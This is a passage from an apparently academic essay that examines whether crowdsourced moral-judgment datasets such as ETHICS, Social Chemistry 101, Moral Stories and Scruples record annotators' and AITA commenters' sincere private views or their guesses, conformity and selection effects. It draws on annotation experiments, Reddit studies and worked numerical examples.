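| 70% against 30% | 56% | Practically never |
| 90% against 10% | 92% | 6% |
| 98% against 2% | Over 99% | 98% |

The check with five workers is fairly weak. It would keep more than a third of the scenarios on which people are evenly divided, and chance would decide their labels. Asking workers to write clear cases and avoid divisive topics probably removes more disagreement, since they then never write the contested scenarios. The threshold for Reddit posts is far stricter and excludes most of those on which even one in ten people disagree with the majority. Upvotes are not independent, so some posts with a larger silent minority will still get through.

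Filtering affects guesses differently from private views. In the invented office, labellers who were guessing could all agree that the woman was wrong. If five labellers gave their private views instead, the filter would keep the scenario 56% of the time, nearly always with the label "not wrong".

The scenarios that remain are mostly like one of the paper's examples, "I broke into a building". People privately think that burglary is wrong, believe that others think so too, and would say so in public. Labellers would give such items the same label whichever of these they were reporting, so a high score on ETHICS cannot show which of them a model has learned.

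*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses a philosophical case for keeping to easy questions, using the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. People are more reliable on easy moral questions, so crowdsourced answers to those questions are better evidence of the right answer. This is a reasonable defence of the filter if labellers answer the moral question themselves, but if they guess what everyone else thinks, pluralistic ignorance could lead them all to the same mistake.

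Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short test scenario. The majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. The scenarios had already gone through a process designed to exclude controversy, so this agreement does not show that Indian and American moral views are nearly the same.

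### Norms supplied in advance

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) used rules from the morality and social norms categories of Social Chemistry 101 as writing prompts, leaving out rules that were controversial or neutral. Workers chose a rule and wrote a short story in which a character pursues a goal in two ways, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. About 12,000 of 14,000 stories remained after a validation round.

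The instructions presented the rules as norms "generally followed by most people in their daily lives", which is an empirical expectation in the terms used here. The original workers had been asked about cultural expectations, and nobody had measured how many people follow the rules. The writers had to describe one character behaving morally and immorally "according to the moral norm". They could choose which rule to use and did not have to agree with it.

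This produces some odd labels. One story starts from the rule that people should be respectful of others at work. James wants to eat lunch at his desk in an open-plan office. In the moral version he gets a salad, and in the immoral one he gets a curry from an Indian takeaway and the smell annoys his co-workers. Few people would privately call buying a curry immoral, and the writer may not have thought it was. The label means only that the writer considered this a way to break the rule.

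Emelin and colleagues say they study people's subjective judgments of others' character and actions, but they asked annotators for something closer to applying a given rule. The consequences in the stories may be more informative about norms. Writers had to choose likely reactions from the people around the character, and they tended to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones. A model could identify the moral action from its consequence alone 98% to 99% of the time. In one story, a woman's friends and community are proud of her if she denounces a corrupt uncle in the police, and lose respect for her if she defends him. Such endings record which behaviour people expect others to reward or punish, as in Bicchieri's stronger condition for following a norm.

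Jiang and colleagues assembled Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, the commonsense part of ETHICS, Moral Stories, and Scruples (a corpus of AITA posts with readers' verdicts). They kept the original judgments, so Delphi learned from descriptions of cultural expectations, actions written to break a given rule, scenarios that seemed clearly wrong to paid workers, and forum votes.

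Delphi's outputs do not separate these sources. It outputs "It's expected" for wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party, which describes a convention. It outputs "It is wrong" for skipping work, which looks like a moral conviction but may well come from someone's description of what employers expect. Talat and colleagues allow, for the sake of argument, that the Norm Bank might be a representative sample of moral judgments. The instructions are a reason to doubt this, even if its makers chose the workers well, because many of the items were never anyone's moral judgment.

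### How much the wording matters

Instructions matter only if they affect workers' answers. Two experiments varied the question and kept the material the same, but neither compared workers' private moral views with their guesses about other people's views.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which aims to collect annotators' different beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which aims to have all annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Forbes and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, to mean describing a culture's norms.

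Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". Another received detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?". The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. They measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance.

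| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The impersonal question made little difference without detailed guidelines. Members of the first group agreed with each other about as often as members of the third did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that people given few instructions fall back on their own views.

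This is some of the better evidence that norm corpora record sincere judgments. The guidelines for Social Chemistry 101 mostly cover the form of a rule and leave its content to the worker. The commonsense task in ETHICS gives workers reference examples but no list of what is wrong. If the result carries over, workers may have written down their own opinions even when the task asked for a culture's expectations.

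But it may not carry over. People could disagree just as much when they guess at a common standard, so similar levels of agreement do not prove that the two groups were doing the same thing. "The criteria for hate speech" also suggests a set of rules that the third group had hardly seen, whereas most adults have spent their lives learning what others consider rude.

Röttger and colleagues also point out that when annotators apply guidelines, disagreement indicates an annotator's error or a gap in the guidelines, whereas when they give their own beliefs, it is part of what the researcher wanted to know. ETHICS removes disagreement as if it were error, although it gave its labellers no rule to apply.

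The other experiment, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), compared questions of fact with questions of judgment. It used four simple made-up codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. There were 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition.

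In the factual condition, people did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if at least one was. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

People were more likely to find the features present when nothing depended on the answer. On average, the factual condition produced more violations for all four codes. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people already disagreed about.

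The difference remained when people in the factual condition were told what the features were for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy. The results also did not depend significantly on whether people in the normative condition judged a violation before or after marking the features, or on whether the question was about violating the code or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer would count against someone. A worker who wrongly says a meal breaks the rules could harm someone, while wrongly describing it as sugary is only a mistake. Training models on the factual labels reduced their accuracy at predicting normative judgments about as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors to the training data.

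The same caution might affect norm corpora. Someone who writes a rule of thumb condemns a type of action without accusing anyone, whereas someone who gives an AITA verdict judges whether a particular person was at fault. If caution has this effect, rules would probably be harsher than verdicts even if the same people with the same beliefs wrote both. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test this, and their participants applied invented codes instead of their own morality. Still, a harsh rule and a lenient verdict would not be enough to show that one was sincere and the other a performance.

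### Workers under review

Researchers who pay workers can reject their answers, and they also read many of them. Forbes and colleagues required a qualification test and reviewed sample rules by hand. Workers who passed began with a few situations, and reviewers read everything they wrote for these, then moved to spot checks and feedback. Emelin and colleagues dropped workers who repeatedly submitted poor stories and ignored corrections.

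Social Chemistry 101 had 137 workers and more than 2,000 rules per worker. Such regular workers had a financial reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers. The reviewers checked whether rules followed the guidelines, but a worker could reasonably think it safer to write "It's bad to smoke" than to defend smoking. Workers could also mark a situation as dark or controversial and skip it, which would remove some of the cases where an honest answer might have been embarrassing.

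These are reasons to suspect social desirability bias. A direct test would give some workers the usual reviewed task and others the same task with answers that no employer could trace to them. The papers on Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Moral Stories report no such comparison, so the size of the bias in these corpora is unknown. Annotators may be less candid than online survey respondents appear to be, because survey respondents do not usually have someone assessing the quality of their opinions.

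Workers also have little reason to misrepresent themselves on some of the questions. Guessing how many people accept a rule or transcribing someone else's verdict reveals nothing embarrassing about the worker. The bias is more likely to affect the rules themselves, where workers chose what to write.

### Fifty guesses about each rule

Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have labels from only one worker, but 400 rules, 100 from each of the four sources, have labels from 50 workers each. A pool of 100 people labelled these 400 rules between November 2019 and May 2020. They were asked what portion of people probably agree with each rule, so their answers are guesses about what others think. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these answers in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* and put the same question to 11 language models.

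Agreement between the workers, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.032. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means that workers agreed no more than chance would predict. Taken at face value, the result would mean that one worker's guess about a rule barely helps predict another worker's guess. That would count against the shared expectations view, which assumes that most people know their community's standards fairly well.

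That figure may understate how much the workers agreed, because alpha is low when all the items are alike, even if the answers are similar. If most people accept nearly all 400 rules, and some workers habitually answer "75–90%" while others answer "over 90%", alpha will be close to 0 even though all the workers believe the rules are popular. However, the rules do not look alike. It would be surprising if workers thought "It is good to be patient" and "You should always help out your family with money" were equally popular.

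The exact value is also odd, because alpha cannot fall below about −0.02 with 50 answers for every rule. Galarnyk and colleagues may have calculated it from grouped or incomplete answers. The safest conclusion is that individual guesses are noisy, which matters for the hundreds of thousands of rules that have only one guess. The result does not show that the workers privately disagreed about the rules, because nobody asked for their own views.

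Forbes and colleagues earlier analyzed a set of 400 rules, each labeled by 50 workers, and found that the guesses about agreement depended partly on who was guessing. Women and people in more urban areas estimated higher agreement than others. The effects were small, but all the workers were supposed to be estimating the same thing. The pressure label, which covers people's own experience, was related only to the politics of the worker's state, and very weakly.

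Galarnyk and colleagues found a related pattern in the language models they tested in August 2024. Nine of the 11 models were closer to workers aged 18 to 29 than to any other age group. These models may be reproducing what young people believe everyone thinks, which may differ from what young people think themselves.

Workers' answers may differ because they live among different people and correctly report what those people believe. They may also differ because of the false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others agree with them. The agreement labels would then partly reflect the workers' private beliefs. Social Chemistry 101 cannot separate the two effects because it collected only the workers' guesses about what other people believe.

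## Whether an audience changes verdicts on Reddit

Unlike paid annotators, AITA commenters write in public, often below other people's verdicts, and thousands of strangers can vote on their comments. If an audience distorts any of the norm corpora, it should distort those built from AITA.

### From a quarrel to a label

A thread begins with a post whose title starts with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") if the poster hasn't acted yet. In one post, the writer told a salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but the writer thought it had saved everyone time. Even the first commenter has therefore read two opinions and knows which one the poster would prefer to hear.

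A reply directly to the post can carry one of five labels: YTA, NTA, ESH (everyone was at fault), NAH (nobody was) or INFO (the commenter needs to know more). Labels in replies to other comments don't count. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) write in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* that, under the voting rules, readers should upvote comments whose label they think is correct and downvote only spam, harassment and off-topic comments.

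After 18 hours the forum attaches an official verdict to the post, but researchers disagree about how it picks one. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, describe a bot that copies the label from the comment with the highest score. Goglia and colleagues say that the forum adds up the upvotes for each label. Suppose one witty YTA comment has 900 upvotes and ten NTA comments have 200 each. Copying the top comment gives YTA, while adding up the upvotes gives NTA by 2,000 to 900. A verdict copied from the top comment is therefore weak evidence of how readers divided.

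| Step | Opinions that people can see or anticipate |
|---|---|
| A user writes the post | What the people in the conflict think, and how the forum has treated similar posts |
| The first readers comment | Any opinions the post reports, and the likely reaction of later readers |
| More readers comment | Earlier comments and their labels, often with scores |
| Readers vote | The same comments, and any scores that are visible |
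| Newcomers comment after 18 hours | All of this and the official verdict |

Reddit lets a forum's moderators hide the scores of new comments for a while so that readers don't just follow the crowd. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), a study of another forum, reproduces a comment whose score was still hidden after ten hours. Moderators can also shuffle the comments so that the most popular one doesn't always come first. Neither setting hides the labels, so a reader who sees six NTAs in a row can still guess how the vote is going.

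Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built the *Scruples* dataset from Reddit threads from November 2018 to April 2019. They removed deleted posts and unusable comments. They used only direct replies to the post, partly to make the judgments more independent of one another, and counted how many commenters gave each label, ignoring upvotes. The dataset has 32,766 posts, which they call anecdotes, and 626,714 judgments. In a subset of 2,500 posts, 54.4% of the judgments blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the poster.

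Lourie and colleagues treat the share of commenters who give a label as an estimate of the probability that a member of the community "holds that opinion". This assumes that commenters write what they think and that members who did not comment would have split the same way. Half of the posts in Scruples also have eight judgments or fewer. The salesperson post has seven, all of which blame the salesperson. If one community member in ten disagreed, seven commenters answering independently would still all blame the salesperson 48% of the time. Direct replies are not fully independent either, because commenters can read the other replies first.

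Posters respond to the audience too, sometimes by editing the post to answer criticism. Lourie and colleagues recovered the original text from a copy that a bot saves in the comments, so that edits would not reveal the verdict to a model. Some commenters may have judged the edited version, in which case the dataset pairs their verdicts with a text they did not read.

Scruples also includes 10,000 comparisons made without a public audience. Paid workers saw two short descriptions of actions, taken from AITA titles, and chose the less ethical one. In one comparison, all five workers thought it worse to ask a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. These answers can't be used to check the forum's verdicts against private judgments, because the workers never read the stories. Lourie and colleagues had also vetted workers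 with a program that estimates reliability from how much workers agree with one another, so someone with sincere but unusual views might have failed.

### Three explanations for the same thread

A thread that leans towards YTA might lean further that way in later comments for several reasons. Some readers who privately think NTA might write YTA to please the crowd, which is preference falsification. Others might change their minds after reading the comments. Still others might think NTA but leave without commenting. In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this last process a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are outnumbered keep quiet, making their side look smaller and discouraging others from speaking.

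In the invented figures below, 100 readers arrive when the thread already leans toward one verdict. On arrival, 60 think YTA and 40 think NTA.

| What the later readers do | Privately think YTA afterwards | Write YTA | Write NTA | YTA share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All write what they thought on arrival | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 are persuaded and write YTA | 75 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 15 write YTA without believing it | 60 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
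| 20 who think NTA say nothing | 60 | 60 | 20 | 75% |

A researcher who counted labels would get 75% whether people had been persuaded, had pretended to agree or had kept quiet. If they were persuaded, the figure matches what these readers now think, but it contains fewer than 100 independent opinions. If they pretended, it doesn't match what they think, although it may be a fair guide to what the forum rewards. If they kept quiet, it doesn't match what readers think even though every comment is sincere.

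To separate these cases, a researcher would have to ask the later readers privately what they think and count those who left without commenting. Reddit threads contain neither kind of information. The later readers may also have been more inclined towards YTA from the start, without any influence.

### Before and after the official verdict

Goglia and colleagues used the 18-hour rule to test whether newcomers, who could see the verdict next to the title, moved towards that verdict. They collected 6,366 AITA threads with about 6.4 million comments and kept the 4,695 that had at least 50 comments after the verdict.

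They measured disagreement in a thread by its entropy, H = −Σ *p*(*j*) log *p*(*j*), where *p*(*j*) is the share of judgments with label *j*. They rescaled it so that 0 means everyone gives the same label and 1 means all the labels are equally common. If newcomers conformed to the verdict, entropy should drop after hour 18, but on average it stayed about the same.

The comments did change in other ways. In a sample of 800 threads, Goglia and colleagues compared the last two batches of 50 comments before the verdict with the first 50 after it. The mix of labels was nearly identical in the two earlier batches but clearly different after the verdict. The largest change was in the share of comments with no label, which grew from about half.

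Goglia and colleagues then compared the 12 hours before the announcement with the 12 hours after. After a YTA or NTA verdict, newcomers gave the winning label slightly more often than people had just before. After an ESH or NAH verdict, they gave it less often. Goglia and colleagues describe their findings as anti-conformity, but they also say there was no collective movement in either direction. The slight conformity may apply to most threads, since YTA and NTA make up 84% of the judgments in the Scruples subset and are probably also the most common verdicts.

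Some of the apparent backlash against ESH and NAH verdicts could be a statistical artefact. These labels are rare, so they tend to win in threads where an unusual number of early readers happened to favour them. Even if newcomers ignored the verdict entirely, they would use the label at a more ordinary rate, and its share would drop at exactly hour 18. Goglia and colleagues repeated their main analysis with false announcement times at 6 and 12 hours and found much smaller effects. That makes a gradual trend a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the artefact, because only comments and votes from before hour 18 can affect which label wins.

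The study also can't show anyone changing their mind. Only 1% of users came back after the verdict to post a new label, so the study compares early commenters with late ones. Late commenters may have found the thread differently, or may like arguing about settled cases. Goglia and colleagues say that self-selection and the order in which Reddit displays comments could explain the differences, and they do not claim that the verdict caused them.

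Goglia and colleagues found that labels of every kind generally became less frequent. If the drop were a spiral of silence, with people afraid to contradict the majority, dissenting labels should have become rare while the winning label stayed common. Another possible explanation is that a label posted after hour 18 cannot affect the verdict, so newcomers have less reason to include one.

The more serious limitation for measuring the effect of an audience is that people who commented in hour 17 also had an audience. They could read hundreds of comments, and strangers could vote on theirs. The study tests whether an official announcement adds to the influence of the thread, and it seems to add little. If most of the thread's influence happens in the first hour, a comparison around hour 18 would miss it.

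Goglia and colleagues suggest that the announcement rules out pluralistic ignorance, because users now know what the majority thinks. But users know only which label attracted the most votes. If commenters had been performing for one another, or if one side had mostly kept quiet, the announcement would officially confirm a false impression of what the majority thinks.

### Shown the split in private

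Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,159 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read two of 135 dilemmas from AITA, said whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Some then saw what percentage of AITA commenters had agreed and disagreed with them, some saw how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and some saw both, but the displays included no comments or arguments. A control group instead chose a topic label for the dilemma. Everyone then answered again.

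Chen and colleagues call a judgment "weakened" if the participant switched verdict, or kept the same verdict with less confidence.

| What participants saw between their answers | Judgments weakened | Verdicts switched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| How commenters had split | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% |

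Being outnumbered made the most difference. Among judgments in the group that saw only the split, 27.3% weakened when the participant was in the minority and 7.9% when the participant was in the majority. Agreement increased confidence. Among judgments where confidence could still rise, 25.9% became more confident after participants saw the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

The participants who switched were probably persuaded. No other participant would see their second answer, nobody could upvote it, and everyone earned the same £1.95. Someone who privately thought NTA had no audience to please by writing YTA, so a switch suggests that she had changed her mind or was no longer sure. One participant wrote that the nearly even split left them "a little uncertain either way".

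The researchers were still a kind of audience. Anyone who sees a vote count between two identical questions can guess that the researchers want to know whether people change their answers, and a cooperative participant might change theirs. The control group also answered twice, but without this hint. Chen and colleagues collected written explanations but concluded that they could not determine from these why people changed their answers.

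It is also unclear what participants were persuaded of. If they took "at fault" to mean "at fault by the standards people share", the vote split was direct evidence about those standards, and most people in the minority should have switched when they saw it. But nearly three quarters of the minority judgments did not weaken at all, which counts against the view that people judging AITA posts mainly report a common standard. A defender of that view could reply that participants had a different community in mind, and a few did complain that Reddit users are not representative.

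Chen and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison between private and public judgment, because participants gave their first verdict before they saw anyone else's. In the two groups that later saw the split, the first verdict matched the majority of AITA commenters in 633 of 1,072 cases and 608 of 1,084 cases, or 58% overall. On average, 66% of the commenters on these posts were in the majority, so a participant who answered like a randomly chosen commenter would have matched the majority about 66% of the time.

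That eight-point gap is about what one would expect if AITA commenters pull each other towards the majority. Seeing the split raised the switching rate by 5.7 points over the control group. If all those extra switches went towards the majority, agreement in that group would rise from 59% to about 65%.

But the participants differed from Reddit's users in ways that could produce the same gap. Their average age was 39, for example, and nearly a quarter lived in South Africa. Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose posts that had divided commenters. In 105 of the 135 posts, at least 30% of commenters were in the minority. Agreement would presumably be much higher on an ordinary selection of posts, and the gap might be smaller.

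### Upvotes

Reddit does not show who cast a vote, so a voter has no reputation to protect, but voters can often see the running count. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how seeing the count affects the result. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news-sharing site to receive one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no fake vote.

A fake upvote on a comment made the next person to see it 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to cancel them out. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to both changed opinions and more people voting. The herding appeared in comments on politics, culture and business, but not on some other topics.

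On AITA, a small early lead could matter more than this, since a comment with a high score usually moves up the page, where more people read it and vote. If the bot copies the label of the top comment, luck in the first hour could decide the verdict in a close case. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes for a related reason. They say that votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict.

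Scruples counts comments too, but ETHICS uses votes, and kept an AITA post only if at least 95% of the votes favoured one side. Suppose 40 commenters write NTA and ten write YTA. If three of the NTA comments reach the top and collect 2,000 upvotes, while the YTA comments collect 60 in total, the post passes the filter with 97% agreement even though one in five commenters disagreed. A model trained on the result would learn that the case was clear. The filter may therefore let through more disagreement than its threshold suggests, even though it looked much stricter than a vote among five workers.

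All of this can happen even if everyone is sincere. Someone who upvotes the top comment may fully agree with it but have read it before forming her own view.

### Rewards for outrage

Commenters, unlike voters, can receive upvotes that add to their account's public score, and regular users can learn which comments do well. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They found that people who had received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Users also matched the level of outrage in their networks, and those in more ideologically extreme networks responded less to feedback on individual tweets.

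In two further experiments with 240 participants in total, people on a simulated social network chose which posts to share and received likes for them. They learned to choose outraged posts when those earned more likes. This makes it more plausible that the rewards caused the change on Twitter, where people who attract likes might differ from others in many ways.

If AITA works similarly, a regular commenter whose blunt YTAs are upvoted will write more of them. Her comments would then become a worse guide to how strongly she feels, or perhaps she would come to feel as strongly as she writes. Brady and colleagues measured expression, so their results fit either possibility. Like most research on online outrage, theirs was mainly about politics. On AITA, defending the poster can be as popular as condemning them, and more commenters write NTA than YTA. Outrage in an NTA thread would be directed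 at the other person in the dispute, so rewards might make verdicts more emphatic without making them harsher on posters.

### Enforcing a norm one rejects

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) provides the most direct evidence that people condemn others for things they do not privately mind. In one experiment, participants tasted wines after seeing ratings they believed came from other tasters. Many went along with the group's odd opinion. They then evaluated the other tasters, including one who had refused to go along. Those who gave their evaluations in public criticised this dissenter, while those who gave them in private were kinder. A second experiment found similar public criticism when people judged an academic text that was really nonsense.

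Willer and colleagues argue that people who have conformed under pressure worry about looking like fakes, and that criticising a dissenter helps them look sincere. A third experiment suggested that it does, since observers took the criticism as a sign of real conviction. This extends Bicchieri's veil example. A woman who dislikes the veil might wear one and also scold a neighbour who does not, and the scolding would persuade others that she believes in veiling.

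Participants in the wine-tasting experiment had already committed themselves to an opinion and had to evaluate the dissenter. On AITA, nobody is waiting for a particular user's verdict, and a person who dislikes the majority's view can read something else. People who can stay silent without consequence have little reason to lie, so applying the wine-tasting result directly to the forum would be misleading. The result fits better where people have to speak, as at the staff meeting about the envelope.

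*Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (Capraro, Jordan and Tappin, 2021) reports four experiments in which 9,601 participants chose between dividing money equally and dividing it unequally for a larger total. The wording sometimes presented one option as the moral one. Some participants knew that a partner in a later game would see their choice and might trust them more or less because of it.

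Moral wording affected choices, but being observed did not significantly strengthen its effect. In the fourth experiment, participants instead learned what other people considered moral, and this information had more influence on those whose choices were visible. An audience seems to have made people more responsive to others' moral expectations, but not to moral language in general.

This suggests that on AITA, the audience matters most once commenters can see which way a thread leans. The first commenter on the salesperson post has to guess what readers will think, but the fiftieth can read the earlier comments. However, the experiments involved money and a partner who could respond, and a commenter judging a stranger's manners has much less at stake.

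### What a pseudonym protects

The main reason to doubt that AITA commenters are pretending is that they use pseudonyms and so have little to lose. Goglia and colleagues found that disagreement remained moderate or high after the official verdict, so many people were willing to contradict it publicly. Comments that disagreed with the verdict did not contain significantly more conflict language. Dissent on the forum therefore seems fairly ordinary and not limited to the angriest users.

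Goglia and colleagues suggest that disinhibition, psychologists' term for the loosening of restraint online, might explain why newcomers did not conform, but they did not measure it. The social identity model of deindividuation effects predicts that anonymous people who identify strongly with a group conform more than they would face to face, because they think of themselves as members rather than individuals. Goglia and colleagues cite recent work that contradicts this prediction, and they found little language about shared identity in AITA comments. Strong group loyalty is therefore an unlikely source of conformity on the forum, though regular users may feel more of it than the average commenter.

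Commenters who use a pseudonym can still be persuaded. Someone with nothing to fear can read twenty confident NTAs and decide that they must be right, and Chen and colleagues' participants changed their answers without reading the arguments. A pseudonym also gives people no reason to speak when they expect to be outvoted. Present evidence therefore suggests that persuasion and silence are likelier than widespread pretence to explain any distortion in AITA's verdicts, although only persuasion has experimental support with AITA posts.

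Researchers could run a better test by recruiting regular AITA readers and randomly showing some of them the whole thread and others only the post. Half of each group would answer publicly on the forum and half privately, and anyone could decline to answer. The researchers would later ask everyone in private what they thought. If the thread persuaded people, the private views of those who saw it would differ from the private views of those who didn't. If people were pretending, their public answers would contradict their private ones. If people were keeping quiet about their views, some who had declined to answer would give an opinion in private.

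## Who posts, who comments and which conflicts get told

The comments in a thread can misrepresent what its readers think even if every commenter is sincere. Writing a comment takes some effort, and people on one side of a quarrel may be more willing to make it than people on the other.

### How a private majority can lose

Suppose a share *p* of a thread's readers privately condemn the poster and the rest would defend her. Condemners comment at a rate *a* and defenders at a rate *b*, and everyone who comments writes what she thinks. The share of posted verdicts that condemn the poster is then

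*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 10,000 people read a post, with *p* = 0.55, *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.04. Of the 5,500 who condemn the poster, 2% comment, which gives 110 YTAs. Of the 4,500 who would defend her, 4% comment, which gives 180 NTAs. About 38% of the posted verdicts therefore condemn her, although 55% of the readers do and every commenter gave their real opinion.

Defenders might comment more because the poster can read their support, while people who think badly of her see no point in saying so. But anger could just as easily make condemners comment more.

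The result depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it would be the same if 0.02% and 0.04% of readers commented. A larger thread wouldn't correct it, because a million readers with these habits would also produce 38%. The majority of readers becomes a minority of commenters whenever *a*/*b* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 0.82 here, so condemners need only comment about a fifth less often than defenders. This kind of selection can therefore easily reverse a close case. It can rarely reverse a lopsided one, because if 90% of readers condemned the poster, defenders would have to comment more than nine times as often as condemners to outnumber them in the thread.

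Uneven response rates can make a lopsided case look nearly unanimous. If 90% of readers agree on a verdict and respond a little over twice as often as the other 10%, they make up 95% of the responses. The ETHICS benchmark required that level of agreement for AITA posts. ETHICS used upvotes rather than comments, but the same arithmetic applies to voting rates.

### Who comments

Most visitors to AITA write nothing. Chen and colleagues cite Reddit's August 2026 figures of 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions. That is about one contribution for every 22 visitors, and some people contribute many times.

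In August 2019 a journalist surveyed the forum's users with the help of its moderators. More than 15,000 people responded, about 1.5% of the users at the time, according to Vice's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’*. Just over half had never posted or commented. Another 32% had commented in the past, 14% commented sometimes, and 3.6% frequently. The respondents were volunteers, and people who never comment may also be less likely to fill in a survey, so the share of silent readers among all users could be higher.

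Most of the respondents (77%) were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or over. More than 80% were white, about three quarters placed themselves left of centre, and almost 70% had never been married. The verdicts on a marital quarrel could therefore be sincere and still come mostly from people who have never married.

The survey also asked respondents for their main reason for visiting. Of these, 43% chose "privately" considering moral scenarios and 39% chose entertainment. Just over 7% said they enjoyed passing judgment, privately or in a comment, and 2.7% wanted to help the poster. Many silent readers therefore probably just like reading about other people's quarrels, rather than staying silent out of fear. If their silence doesn't depend on which side they favour, *a* equals *b* and the posted verdicts are a fair sample of readers' views.

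Willingness to comment may depend on people's values. Respondents also completed a standard questionnaire on how much they care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Those who scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they visited because they enjoyed judging others publicly, while those who scored higher on harm and fairness were more likely to say they enjoyed helping. If the two groups also tend to reach different verdicts, the group that comments more will have too much influence. Daniel Relihan, the psychologist who analysed the answers, warned that these were simple correlations with no controls.

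A minority of commenters write most of the verdicts. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, started with 364,000 verdicts by 104,000 people on 21,000 posts. The 13,000 people who had given more than five verdicts each, an eighth of the commenters, wrote 210,000 verdicts, or 58% of the total. This is much less concentrated than political posting on Twitter, where a tenth of users write nearly everything.

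The regulars also judge much like everyone else. They condemned the poster in about 29% of their verdicts, compared with about 32% for the other 91,000 people. Weighting each person equally, rather than each verdict, would raise the overall condemnation rate from 30% to about 32%. On this measure, AITA's busiest users are slightly milder than the rest, whereas the funhouse-mirror account of social media depends on the busiest users being unusually extreme.

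Plepi and colleagues also trained models to predict how a particular commenter would judge a particular post. One model received only an ID for each commenter. For commenters missing from its training data, the ID carried no information, yet the model still predicted 84.3% of their verdicts correctly. For posts missing from its training data, it predicted only 66.7% correctly, and always answering NTA would probably have done better. Some commenters' verdicts on a post are thus a good guide to another commenter's verdict. This suggests that the verdicts depend more on the story than on which of the forum's commenters respond. The finding doesn't extend to readers who never comment, because the models had no verdicts from them.

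Who comments makes a small difference to the judgments posters receive. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*, studied 126,716 comments by 18,111 people who had mentioned their gender and age in their own posts. Commenters who shared the poster's gender were 3.18 percentage points more likely to side with the poster. The difference was about 5.4 points when the poster's opponent was of the other gender, and there was no difference when poster and opponent were of the same gender. Closeness in age had a smaller effect.

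Hou and colleagues treat this as a sign of sympathy with one's own group, but differing comment rates could also produce it. Women readers might be evenly divided over a quarrel between a wife and a husband, while those who side with the wife are more likely to comment. Comments alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the counts allow

Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, collected 7,500 AITA threads with at least 50 comments each, from January 2017 to August 2019. They counted 717,006 comments saying that the poster was not at fault (NTA), 372,850 saying that the poster was (YTA), 91,903 saying that nobody was and 79,059 saying that everybody was. Including the last group, 36% of these comments blamed the poster.

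The table applies the formula in reverse to show what share of readers might have been condemners in private if one side had commented twice as often as the other. It treats each dataset as if it were one large thread.

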